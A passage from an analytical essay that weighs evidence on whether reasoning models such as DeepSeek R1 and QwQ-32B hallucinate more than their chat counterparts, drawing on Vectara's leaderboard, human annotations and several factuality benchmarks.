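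The real scores have the same general shape. The medians for R1 and V3 were almost equal, but R1's standard deviation was about four times V3's. The cut-off lies 1.4 standard deviations below R1's mean score and 7 below V3's, so far more of R1's summaries fall under it. For OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Vectara reported similar medians (0.93 and 0.94) and similar standard deviations (0.12 and 0.11), and their hallucination rates differ by less than a point. R1's typical summary scored almost as well as o1's, so its much higher hallucination rate comes from the wider spread.

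A wide spread of scores may reflect real differences in quality. If R1 writes good summaries most of the time and bad ones in a minority of cases, the rate should reflect that. The 0.5 cut-off would make the rate misleading only if most of the low scores were just under 0.5 and belonged to sound summaries. Vectara could test this by recalculating the rates at other cut-offs, such as 0.3 and 0.7, but its two posts on R1 give rates for only one cut-off. Its human annotations do provide direct evidence on this question.

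### Fifty pairs read by people

For its second post, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles where HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people read both summaries of each article, marked any hallucinations, and classified each one as benign or non-benign.

| Annotators' verdict | R1 summaries | V3 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 |
| – benign only | 33 | 7 |
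| – not benign | 13 | 12 |
| Not hallucinated | 4 | 31 |

These figures are not overall hallucination rates, because the sample includes only articles for which HHEM passed one model's summary and failed the other's. On most of the leaderboard's articles, it passed both. R1's rate of 46 in 50 is therefore far higher than its rate over ordinary articles. HHEM's mistakes are also more common in the sample than across the leaderboard.

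The sample does suit the narrower question of whether HHEM's gap between the two models is real. Articles where HHEM flags both models or neither add equally to both rates, so the whole gap comes from articles where it flags only one, the kind Vectara sampled. On the leaderboard's 831 articles, HHEM flagged about 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's. Its verdicts must therefore have differed on at least 87 articles, if it flagged R1 wherever it flagged V3, and at most 151, if it never flagged both.

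The annotators found 27 more hallucinated summaries by R1 than by V3 in 50 articles. If the same proportion holds across 87 to 151 articles, R1 would have 47 to 82 more hallucinated summaries than V3, which would account for about 6 to 10 percentage points of the leaderboard's 10.4-point gap. R1 had only one more summary with non-benign hallucinations than V3 in the 50 articles, which scales up to less than half a point. Most of the gap is therefore real only if benign hallucinations count.

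The second half of that result is less certain. The sample has only 50 summaries per model, so the margin of error on the difference between 13 and 12 is about 17 percentage points. On the full leaderboard, either R1 or V3 could have a non-benign hallucination rate up to about 3.5 points higher than the other's. No one read the articles for which HHEM passed both summaries, so either model may have hallucinated there unnoticed.

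Vectara then counted benign cases as hallucinations and compared the annotators' verdicts with those of HHEM and three LLM judges. The last row of this table gives calculated results for a hypothetical judge that passes every summary.

| Judge | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| LLM, simple question | 14% | 63% |
| LLM, step-by-step FACTS prompt | 17% | 67% |
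| LLM, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Passes everything | 8% | 62% |

On R1's summaries, the judge using the FACTS prompt did little better than one that approves everything. The gap shrank so much when LLM judges replaced HHEM largely because the LLM judges missed most of what R1 added. Agreement of 17% means about eight or nine correct verdicts out of 50, so the judge missed at least four of R1's 13 non-benign hallucinations even if every correct verdict was for one of them. The smaller gap in the FACTS results is therefore poor evidence that R1 and V3 are about equally faithful.

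The same table is evidence against the idea that the cut-off created the gap. HHEM disagreed with the annotators on six of R1's summaries and 15 of V3's. Since it flagged exactly one summary in each pair, only a few combinations of errors are possible. In all of them, HHEM flagged between 40 and 46 of R1's summaries, and the annotators cleared at most three of those. Nearly all the R1 summaries that scored below 0.5 therefore contained something that the article did not, whatever their exact scores.

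HHEM was much less reliable on V3. It passed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which the annotators found a hallucination. V3's published hallucination rate of 3.9% is therefore probably too low by the strict definition, and the nearly fourfold ratio between the models' rates is probably too high. On the sampled articles, the annotators' ratio was 2.4.

Vectara ran this check on its own product and ended the post by recommending HHEM over LLM judges. It does not report how often the five annotators agreed or whether they knew which model had written each summary. If they knew which summaries were R1's and suspected it of hallucinating more, they could have read those summaries more strictly. But Vectara did publish the counts of 13 and 12, which weaken its headline finding.

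### Whether true additions should count

Giving R1's reasoning to V3 had not raised V3's hallucination rate, so Vectara proposed instead that R1 was "overhelping", adding information that it treated as relevant. The "South Korean" in R1's summary of the *Weekly Idol* article and the "cannabis" in its summary of the police story fit that description, as do two other additions. R1 called the 2011 film *Rio* animated, though the article about it gave only the release date of its sequel. R1 also identified the disease in another article as COVID-19, though the article gave case numbers and deaths on 14 March without naming the disease.

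Vectara also checked whether HHEM had flagged such summaries because of the added words. It measured how much a small change to each word's internal representation would change the score. In the *Rio* summary, "animated" had the strongest influence, and Vectara reported that HHEM also identified the added words in the "cannabis" and "COVID-19" summaries. Three chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but in these cases HHEM was responding to the additions rather than to unrelated features of style.

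Vectara's prompt supports counting these additions, because Vectara told each model to rely "solely" on the passage. Adding a true fact breaks that instruction just as adding a false one does. Readers of a summary usually can't tell which additions are true, either. Someone who read R1's summary of the police story instead of the article would think the police had said "cannabis". A model that adds facts from memory when told not to will also add false ones when its memory is wrong.

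These results show that R1 is less faithful than V3, but not that it is more inclined to fabricate, which is the problem attributed to outcome rewards. A model that fabricated more should have produced more non-benign hallucinations, and R1 produced only one more than V3 in this sample. Among the hallucinated summaries, 72% of R1's were benign, compared with 37% of V3's, though Vectara warns that its way of choosing articles may have inflated R1's share. The clearest difference between the models is that R1 more readily adds true background to a text.

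Whether a hallucination is benign is itself a matter of judgement. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 750 summaries by ten models. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from clearly unwanted hallucinations, and 0.68 with benign as a third category. These figures were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement on some batches was as low as 0. A different group of five people might have classified several of R1's 33 benign summaries as non-benign.

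The same benchmark shows that a chat model can also tend to add background, as R1 does, without producing a reasoning trace. Bao and colleagues found that the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries was a benign hallucination. Claude tied for third place among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but fell to seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too.

Vectara's choice of articles gives every model an opportunity to add background. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a quarter of the leaderboard's articles have 42 words or fewer. Passages that short are hard to condense, and R1's summary of the 13-word *Weekly Idol* article has 16 words. Bao and colleagues found that some models hallucinated more on short passages than on long ones, often by adding outside information. They also note that some passages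 are meant to trick models. One places a song called "Hourglass" next to an unrelated album of the same name, and GPT-4o reported that the song was on the album. V3 summarised the same passages as R1, so the material alone can't explain the gap between them, but a benchmark with fewer short passages might have shown a smaller gap.

### Length, reasoning text and temperature

If every word carried the same small risk of an unsupported statement, V3's rate of 3.9% at 88 words would mean a rate of 3.4% for R1 at 77 words. R1's actual rate is 14.3%, about four times that, so length does not explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models.

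Under the same assumption, length explains only a little over two-fifths of the gap between the two Qwen models. Going from the chat model's 68 words to QwQ-32B-Preview's 202 would raise the hallucination rate from 3.0% to about 8.6%.

The Preview's extra words may be reasoning rather than summary. Vectara called R1 through DeepSeek's own service, which returns the reasoning trace and the final answer in separate fields, so it could grade the answer alone. The short average length of R1's summaries suggests that it did. Vectara ran QwQ-32B-Preview from downloaded weights, and Qwen's sample code for that model returns reasoning and answer as one undivided string. Unless Vectara removed the reasoning, HHEM would have compared remarks about how to approach the task with a news article that could not support them.

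The length is compatible with this. In the *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* experiment with supplied passages, R1's responses to easy questions averaged only about 200 tokens, so a brief trace followed by a summary could plausibly come to 202 words. Vectara's description of its method mentions no step for removing reasoning text. The company has published the summaries, so reading them would settle the point. Until someone does, the Preview's 16.1% is much weaker evidence than R1's 14.3%.

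Temperature also affects the two pairs differently. Vectara set it to 0, against DeepSeek's advice for R1, but that setting almost certainly never reached the model, because DeepSeek says its service accepts a temperature for R1 without an error and then ignores it. A copy of the Chinese version of DeepSeek's guide, last changed in February 2025, contains the same rule, so the rule applied around the time of Vectara's test.

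R1 therefore ran at DeepSeek's own setting, which was probably close to the temperature of 0.6 in the default configuration released with *DeepSeek-R1*. V3 presumably ran at 0. R1's temperature was therefore probably a little higher, and its more random choice of words might have led to hallucinations in a few more summaries. This difference is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap, but Vectara did not check by running V3 at a higher temperature.

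Vectara ran the QwQ-32B-Preview weights itself, so the temperature of 0 would have taken effect. Qwen gave no advice on temperature for the Preview, and its warning against greedy decoding appears in *QwQ-32B*, the later model's card. But the Preview was already prone to reasoning loops, so greedy decoding may well have lengthened its output and lowered its score.

### How far to trust the detectors

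Both small classifiers and large language models do badly at detecting hallucinations in difficult summaries. Bao and colleagues measured this on *FaithBench* using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Guessing or passing every summary would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, and GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt scored 52%. The best method, which splits a summary into separate claims and has GPT-4o check each one, scored 62%. For most detectors, over 70% of errors were unwanted hallucinations that they passed as clean.

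Bao and colleagues chose articles on which popular detectors, including the open version of HHEM, disagreed, so these figures describe hard cases and put HHEM at a particular disadvantage. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports results on three other collections of labelled summaries, none selected this way. The open version of HHEM scored 64% to 77% on them when grading whole summaries. GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt scored 76% to 83%, beating HHEM on each collection by 5 to 18 points.

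That ordering is the reverse of the one in Vectara's 50 pairs. The commercial HHEM may be better than the open one, but the kind of hallucination probably explains more of the reversal. R1's summaries in the 50 pairs contained many benign additions, which HHEM tends to flag and LLM judges tend to pass. If benign cases count as acceptable, the 50 pairs also favour the LLM judges. A judge that passed everything would then be right about 37 of R1's 50 summaries. HHEM flagged at least 40 of them, so it could be right about 23 at most. Neither type of judge is consistently more accurate, and R1's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on which one the evaluator picks.

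HHEM may also undercount hallucinations in Qwen's chat models. On the leaderboard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a hallucination rate of 2.8%, the third lowest of the ten models in *FaithBench*. The human annotators ranked it last, with unwanted hallucinations in 73% of its summaries of the hard articles. If HHEM misses the same kinds of mistake in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model from the same series, that model's rate of 3.0% is too low and the gap with QwQ-32B-Preview is too wide.

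### The Qwen pair under a stronger judge

FaithJudge, the LLM judge that is given human-marked examples before it grades, does better than these detectors. To grade a summary, it uses OpenAI's o3-mini at the high reasoning setting, and the examples are other models' summaries of the same article. On *FaithBench*, with the benign and questionable cases excluded, its balanced accuracy was 84%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones.

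Benign cases remain difficult. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries. A FaithJudge score therefore counts some additions like "South Korean" but not others, and falls between the scores that the strict and lenient definitions would give.

Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) includes one pair of models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the final version of QwQ-32B. The HHEM leaderboard has only the preview version of QwQ-32B, so its pair is different. FaithJudge also uses a better judge and a stricter prompt that forbids both outside knowledge and inference.

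| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, hard articles | 26 of 72 (36.1%) | 36 of 72 (50.0%) | 13.9 (−2.1 to 29.9) |
| Summaries, other articles | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 45 of 150 (30.0%) | 16.7 (7.5 to 25.8) |
| Answers from supplied passages | 9 of 139 (6.5%) | 9 of 139 (6.5%) | 0 (−5.8 to 5.8) |
| Descriptions of business data | 43 of 150 (28.7%) | 36 of 150 (24.0%) | −4.7 (−14.6 to 5.3) |
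| All tasks | 98 of 511 (19.2%) | 126 of 511 (24.7%) | 5.5 (0.4 to 10.5) |

The reasoning model clearly hallucinated more often in summaries. Across both sets of articles, QwQ-32B hallucinated in 81 of 222 summaries and the chat model in 46, a difference of about 16 percentage points with a margin of error of 8. Quirks of HHEM can't explain the difference, because HHEM wasn't used in the grading. Reasoning text left in the output probably isn't the cause either, since it would also have harmed QwQ-32B's answers to questions, and the two models did about equally well on those.

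The gap appeared only in summaries, which counts somewhat against the theory that outcome rewards produce a general habit of inventing things. Such a habit should also appear when a model answers questions from a passage or describes a restaurant from a database entry. QwQ-32B did no worse than the chat model built on the same base on either task, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected in these samples. Summarizing gives a model more freedom than answering a question does, and a model inclined to add context may use that freedom.

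Reasoning does not consistently raise hallucination rates in other model families on the same board. Vectara tested three Claude models with and without extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same either way, while Claude Opus 4's hallucination rate fell from 19.6% to 14.1% with thinking on, a difference just outside sampling error. The board lists DeepSeek's R1-0528 but not V3 or the original R1, so this judge has not yet been used to compare the two models whose results started the debate.

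## Tests of the same model pairs on answering from memory

Most of R1's extra hallucinations in Vectara's summaries were true details that were not in the articles. Such additions cannot explain a gap when a model answers from memory, because there is no source text to go beyond. If R1 mentions in such an answer that *Weekly Idol* is a South Korean programme, a fact-checker marks the detail as correct.

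The results depend on answer length. In answers of several paragraphs, the share of claims that can be confirmed is lower for R1 and QwQ-32B than for their chat siblings. On short questions with a single right answer, R1 and its chat sibling do about equally well. One study reports large gaps on short questions too, but some of its scores are so low that they probably reflect missing answers as well as false ones.

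### Long answers, checked claim by claim

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares R1 with V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B (presumably the Instruct version), on six sets of questions. Biography covers the lives of 183 people chosen from Wikipedia. LongFact has 250 questions about particular objects and concepts, FAVA has 141 requests for information, and AlpacaFact has 241. FactBench-Hard has 532 prompts from real chatbot conversations, selected because they tend to make models hallucinate. Factory-Hard has difficult prompts that people have checked.

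An automatic method called VeriScore graded the answers. A language model goes through each answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that can be verified. The program then searches Google for evidence on each claim, and another language model decides whether the search results support it. Factual precision is the share of extracted claims that pass:

factual precision = supported claims / all extracted claims

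If 30 of an answer's 50 claims are supported, its precision is 60%. A claim fails whenever the search results don't support it, so a true but obscure statement can lower a model's precision.

| Factual precision | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.0% | 65.3% | 73.6% | 56.7% |
| FAVA | 63.0% | 50.8% | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 66.9% | 55.5% | 65.7% | 53.1% |
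| Biography | 39.8% | 31.8% | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.3% | 14.8% | 22.6% | 13.9% |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.9% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 46.1% |
| Average | 55.0% | 44.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% |

Both reasoning models scored lower than their chat counterparts on all six sets, R1 by 7 to 13 points and QwQ-32B by 8 to 17. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, but lower scores in all twelve comparisons, over more than 1,300 questions, are very unlikely to be due to chance.

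A model can raise its precision by saying less, so precision alone can mislead. An answer of one correct sentence scores 100%, while a detailed answer with 45 correct claims and 5 wrong ones scores 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the supported claims in each answer. The counts of unsupported claims in the next table are estimates, calculated from the number of supported claims and the precision on each set.

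| Average per answer | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 30.7 | 27.0 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| Unsupported claims (estimated) | 25 | 32 | 20 | 43 |

The estimates are probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues publish an actual count of 22 unsupported claims for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same calculation gives 27.

QwQ-32B gave more detailed but less precise answers than the chat model built on the same base. It made about five more supported claims per answer, but also about 23 more unsupported ones. On Biography, it made roughly 31 more claims per answer, but only 0.6 more supported claims. Some of the lower precision may come from answer length, since a model that writes more has to include facts it recalls less reliably.

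R1 showed no such trade-off. It produced about as many claims per answer as V3 (roughly 59 against 55), but fewer were supported. Answer length therefore explains little of the gap between the DeepSeek models. The similar totals also suggest that VeriScore graded only R1's final answers, because a reasoning trace would have added many more claims.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare whole answers from each pair of models and choose the one that better followed the user's instructions. It more often chose the less precise answers, preferring R1 over V3 55% of the time and QwQ-32B over Qwen2.5-32B 68% of the time. On Factory-Hard, it preferred QwQ-32B's answers in 75.7% of comparisons, even though search results supported only 13.9% of their claims.

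That preference suggests a cause other than outcome rewards. A developer who trains a model on such a judge's verdicts may be rewarding confident detail whether or not it is true. R1's last round of training included preference scores for helpfulness, and its win rate with the same kind of judge rose sharply in that round. But V3 also had preference training, and nobody has measured R1's factual precision before and after the final round.

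Chen and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, that reinforcement learning for reasoning focuses on mathematics and code and neglects factuality. Their comparison of existing models cannot test this hypothesis, but they later trained their own model with a reward for factual answers.

The study also has no human validation, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per response. In Vectara's test, the gap between the models changed considerably when people read the flagged text in the summaries. If R1 tends to choose more obscure details than V3, some of its unsupported claims may be true, and the search may have missed the evidence for them. Checking a few hundred of those claims by hand would show how many are false.

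### Short questions with one right answer

Short questions are easier to grade because the grader only has to compare the answer with a reference. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short questions about little-known facts, and C-SimpleQA is its Chinese counterpart. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the share of correct answers on both for V3, R1-Zero and each stage of R1's training.

| Model | SimpleQA | C-SimpleQA |
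|---|---|---|
| V3 | 24.9% | 68.0% |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1 after stage 1 (imitation) | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1 after stage 2 (reinforcement learning) | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1 after stage 3 (imitation, from the base model again) | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1, finished (reinforcement learning) | 30.1% | 63.7% |

R1 is more accurate than V3 in English and less accurate in Chinese. There is no sign in the scores that outcome rewards damage a model's memory for facts. R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome and format rewards and no imitation, has the highest English score in the table. In R1's training, the two rounds of reinforcement learning raised the English score by 10.4 and 5.2 points.

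The Chinese score also rose in the second stage, but it fell by 3.2 points in the last one. DeepSeek added scores for harmlessness in that stage, which may have made R1 decline more questions.

These figures count only correct answers, so they can't show whether R1 also gave more wrong ones.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, separates the two kinds of failure for later versions of both DeepSeek models. Team members wrote questions from their own specialised interests, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. They kept 39, each of which at least one language model had answered wrongly. Every model answered the set four times, and GPT-4.1-mini graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the four runs. It also includes two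 newer pairs that Qwen released as separate Instruct and Thinking models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 75.0% ± 5.3 | 22.4% ± 5.3 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.7% ± 6.1 | 25.0% ± 4.9 | 1.3% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 67.9% ± 4.9 | 32.1% ± 4.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 71.2% ± 3.2 | 28.8% ± 3.2 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
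| Qwen3-235B-2507 Instruct | 57.7% ± 3.3 | 39.7% ± 3.3 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 Thinking | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 34.0% ± 3.2 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 49.4% ± 2.5 | 46.8% ± 3.8 | 3.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 52.6% ± 3.3 | 42.9% ± 4.4 | 4.5% ± 1.3 |

The *FlagEval Findings Report* says that R1-0528 seems to hallucinate slightly more than V3-0324, but the 2.6-point difference is one question out of 39. In each of the other three comparisons, there were one or two fewer wrong answers with reasoning. The standard deviations measure only how much a model's answers varied between runs. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty, since a score of 75% on 39 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points.

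V3-0324 and R1-0528 also had nearly equal hallucination rates on Vectara's original leaderboard, so their similar scores here don't show how the original V3 and R1 would compare. R1 and V3 scored similarly on factual hallucination in HKU Business School's Chinese test.

All eight entries declined fewer than 5% of the questions. When the DeepSeek models lacked the right answer, they nearly always gave a wrong one, with or without reasoning. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, V3-0324 answered about 90% wrongly and declined the rest. R1-0528 answered about 95% of such questions wrongly, and V3.1 answered 100% wrongly in both modes. This test was unlikely to detect whether outcome rewards teach a model to guess instead of admitting ignorance, because the chat models were already guessing.

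R1 can match V3 on short questions and still have lower precision in long answers because a short question specifies the fact to recall, while a long answer also requires the model to select which facts to include. A cautious model can leave out what it doesn't know well. R1's weakness may therefore lie less in what it remembers than in what it asserts. In the FaithJudge results, the Qwen pair similarly had a clear gap in summaries and none in answers to questions about a text.

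### More right answers and more wrong ones

A model can become both more accurate and more prone to hallucination only if it declines fewer questions. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so each time a model guesses instead of abstaining, it adds to either the correct answers or the wrong ones.

In FlagEval's test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and 7.1% wrongly at its low reasoning setting, and declined 32.7%. At the high setting, it answered 64.7% correctly and 26.3% wrongly, and declined 9.0%. On the 39 questions, the high setting had about two more correct answers and seven or eight more wrong ones, but it would still rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy alone.

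More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 7.7% of the questions without thinking and 14.7% with thinking, and its share of wrong answers fell from 20.5% to 16.7%.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Hallucination rates were 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, and accuracies were 47%, 59% and 36% respectively. Compared with o1, o3 gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. All three are reasoning models and OpenAI has not disclosed their bases, so the results do not show how a reasoning model compares with a chat model built on the same base.

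Two models can also have the same accuracy and very different hallucination rates. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, medicine and software. They told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, still uses this definition in the version it released in October 2026.

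Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high setting both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 got about 39% wrong and GPT-5 about 49%, for hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The remaining responses were abstentions or partly correct answers. The two models come from different companies, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning training.

Questions about things that do not exist measure a model's readiness to answer more directly, because the only good response is to decline or point out the problem. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created over 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether the remaining terms existed, what they meant, or when and where they originated. Their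 hallucination rate is the share of queries on which a model failed to abstain.

Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models often had a higher rate of failing to abstain than smaller general-purpose models. One of the reasoning models was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but Jung and Gonen did not test its chat counterpart, so the benchmark provides no same-base comparison. Hallucination rates also varied widely among chat models, with 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B, 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. Ordinary post-training can therefore produce either low or high hallucination rates in models that write no reasoning trace.

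### Large gaps on three older tests

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports the largest differences. Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with chat models on three tests, and every reasoning model hallucinated more on all three.

The tests measure different things. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge. The part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used has 10,000 items, each a question with two candidate answers from which the model must pick the correct one, so it tests whether a model can recognise a false answer rather than whether it would invent one.

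Li and Ng give exact scores for both members of three pairs. Higher is better, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus the score.

| Chat model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 → R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |

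The gaps between V3 and R1 are about 5 points on TruthfulQA, 1 on HaluEval and 6 or 7 on HalluQA, all larger than sampling error. This is the best evidence that R1 does worse than V3 on short factual tasks, but it conflicts with R1's higher score on SimpleQA. Both results could be right, since remembering an obscure date and rejecting a popular myth are different abilities.

The HaluEval scores are hard to interpret, though, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, while picking at random between two candidates would score about 50%. Either the model strongly favored false answers, or many of its outputs contained no usable choice. If its usable choices were right at least half the time, fewer than a quarter of its outputs contained one. Li and Ng required models to put the final answer inside special tags, so a model could have failed by ignoring the tags or never finishing its reasoning.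 The two smaller chat models also scored below 50%, so the problem may not be limited to reasoning models.

Formatting probably doesn't explain most of why R1 scored lower than V3. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was a mistaken step in R1's reasoning, and the second most common was a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. Incomplete outputs were part of a small remaining category. Li and Ng did not publish a similar check for the distilled models, which had the most unusual scores.

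The sampling temperature may also have put some reasoning models at a disadvantage. Li and Ng set it to 1.0 for all models, whereas Qwen recommends 0.6 for QwQ-32B. More random sampling gives a long reasoning trace more chances to go wrong.

The paper attributes the gaps to outcome rewards and supports this with theorems about how such rewards affect training. But four of its six reasoning models are distilled, so they were not themselves trained with outcome rewards. Two of the four, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen versions, also started from a mathematics base, unlike the chat models they are compared with. The Llama pair does share a base, and its large drop, if it is real, came from distillation alone.

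In Li and Ng's results, however, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests: 62.4% to 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval and 56.0% to 53.1% on HalluQA. They did not include this comparison in their six pairs. OpenAI has not said whether the two models share a base, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that do, but it shows that reasoning models don't always do badly on these tests.

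The most useful comparison for separating the causes is between two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B, but only QwQ-32B went through reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B scored higher on TruthfulQA (23.2% against 19.7%), while the distilled model scored higher on HaluEval (33.5% against 29.6%) and HalluQA (26.9% against 23.7%). The model trained to imitate a reasoning model's text therefore scored about as low as the one trained by reinforcement learning, although trouble with the answer format could have pulled both down to the same level.

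## Comparisons with reasoning switched on and off in one model

A reasoning model differs from its chat sibling both in its training and in writing a reasoning trace before it answers, so comparing the two models does not separate these effects. Many newer models can answer with or without a trace, and comparing the two modes measures the effect of writing the trace while the weights stay the same. Researchers can also give the chat model a trace from elsewhere without changing its weights, as Vectara did with the DeepSeek pair.

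### R1's reasoning in V3's prompt

For each article, Vectara inserted R1's reasoning trace into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate run, Vectara gave V3 no trace but added "Let's think step-by-step" to its prompt. The table arranges the hallucination rates by which model wrote the summary.

| Weights | Without a trace | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | 3.3% with R1's trace; 1.5% when told to think step by step |
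| R1 | Not measured | 14.3% |

When V3 read R1's traces, its hallucination rate was 3.3%, 11 points below R1's 14.3%. The margin of error on that gap is about 2.7 points if Vectara used the leaderboard's 831 articles. The text of a trace therefore does not raise the hallucination rate of every model that reads it. With 831 articles, the fall from 3.9% to 3.3% is only about five summaries and could be chance. The fall from 3.9% to 1.5% is about 20 summaries, more than chance would normally produce.

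However, V3 may have ignored or corrected the traces. DeepSeek trained R1 to continue from its own reasoning to an answer, whereas V3 received that reasoning as part of a prompt and could discard anything missing from the article. Vectara also did not report how many of R1's additions were already in its traces. If R1 first introduced "South Korean" when it wrote the *Weekly Idol* summary, the phrase was never in V3's prompt. Counting the additions in the traces, and how many of them V3 repeated, would show whether V3 discarded the additions or never received them.

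The wording of the prompt is a smaller problem. Vectara's added instruction asked for a concise summary, which could have discouraged extra detail. The leaderboard's ordinary prompt already asked for a concise summary, so repeating the request is unlikely to have hidden a ten-point effect. However, Vectara did not report summary lengths for the two new conditions or run a control that paired the same instruction with an unrelated trace.

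No human checked the new summaries either. Vectara's five annotators read only ordinary summaries by R1 and V3, and HHEM had passed most of the V3 summaries in which they found a hallucination. The improvement to 1.5% may therefore be partly due to V3 making fewer of the mistakes HHEM catches and more of the ones it misses. The contrast with R1 is more reliable, because most of R1's hallucinations were added background, which HHEM was good at catching. If V3 had copied many such additions from the traces, its measured rate should have risen.

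The most informative missing test would measure R1's hallucination rate without a reasoning trace. A rate near 14% would mean that training had changed how R1 writes summaries whether or not it reasons first, while a rate near 4% would mean that the trace raises the rate, but only in a model trained to use it. The closest existing evidence comes from V3-0324, the chat model that DeepSeek updated with techniques from R1. Its rate of 8.0% without a reasoning trace suggests that training alone can cause some of the increase.

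### Reasoning effort on Vectara's board

Some developers let users set how much a model reasons. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's leaderboard lists three models at more than one setting.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hallucination rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 4.9% | 84 |
| GPT-5 | High | 1.4% | 96 |
| o4-mini | Low | 6.8% | 82 |
| o4-mini | Default | 4.6% | 82 |
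| o4-mini | High | 5.1% | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off | 4.4% | 98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking on | 4.5% | 100 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was 3.5 points lower at high effort, with a margin of error of 1.7, even though its summaries were longer. For o4-mini, the improvement from low to default effort was of borderline statistical significance, and the small rise in hallucination rate from default to high was well within sampling error. Claude's two rates were effectively equal.

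None of the three models became measurably less faithful with more reasoning, which counts against the idea that longer thinking leads a model to embellish a text. FaithJudge found the same with Claude models, including a lower hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4 with thinking on. However, these tests used short news articles. Vectara has not published results for matching pairs of settings on its harder leaderboard, which would show whether the finding holds for long technical documents.

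### HalluWorld's controlled worlds

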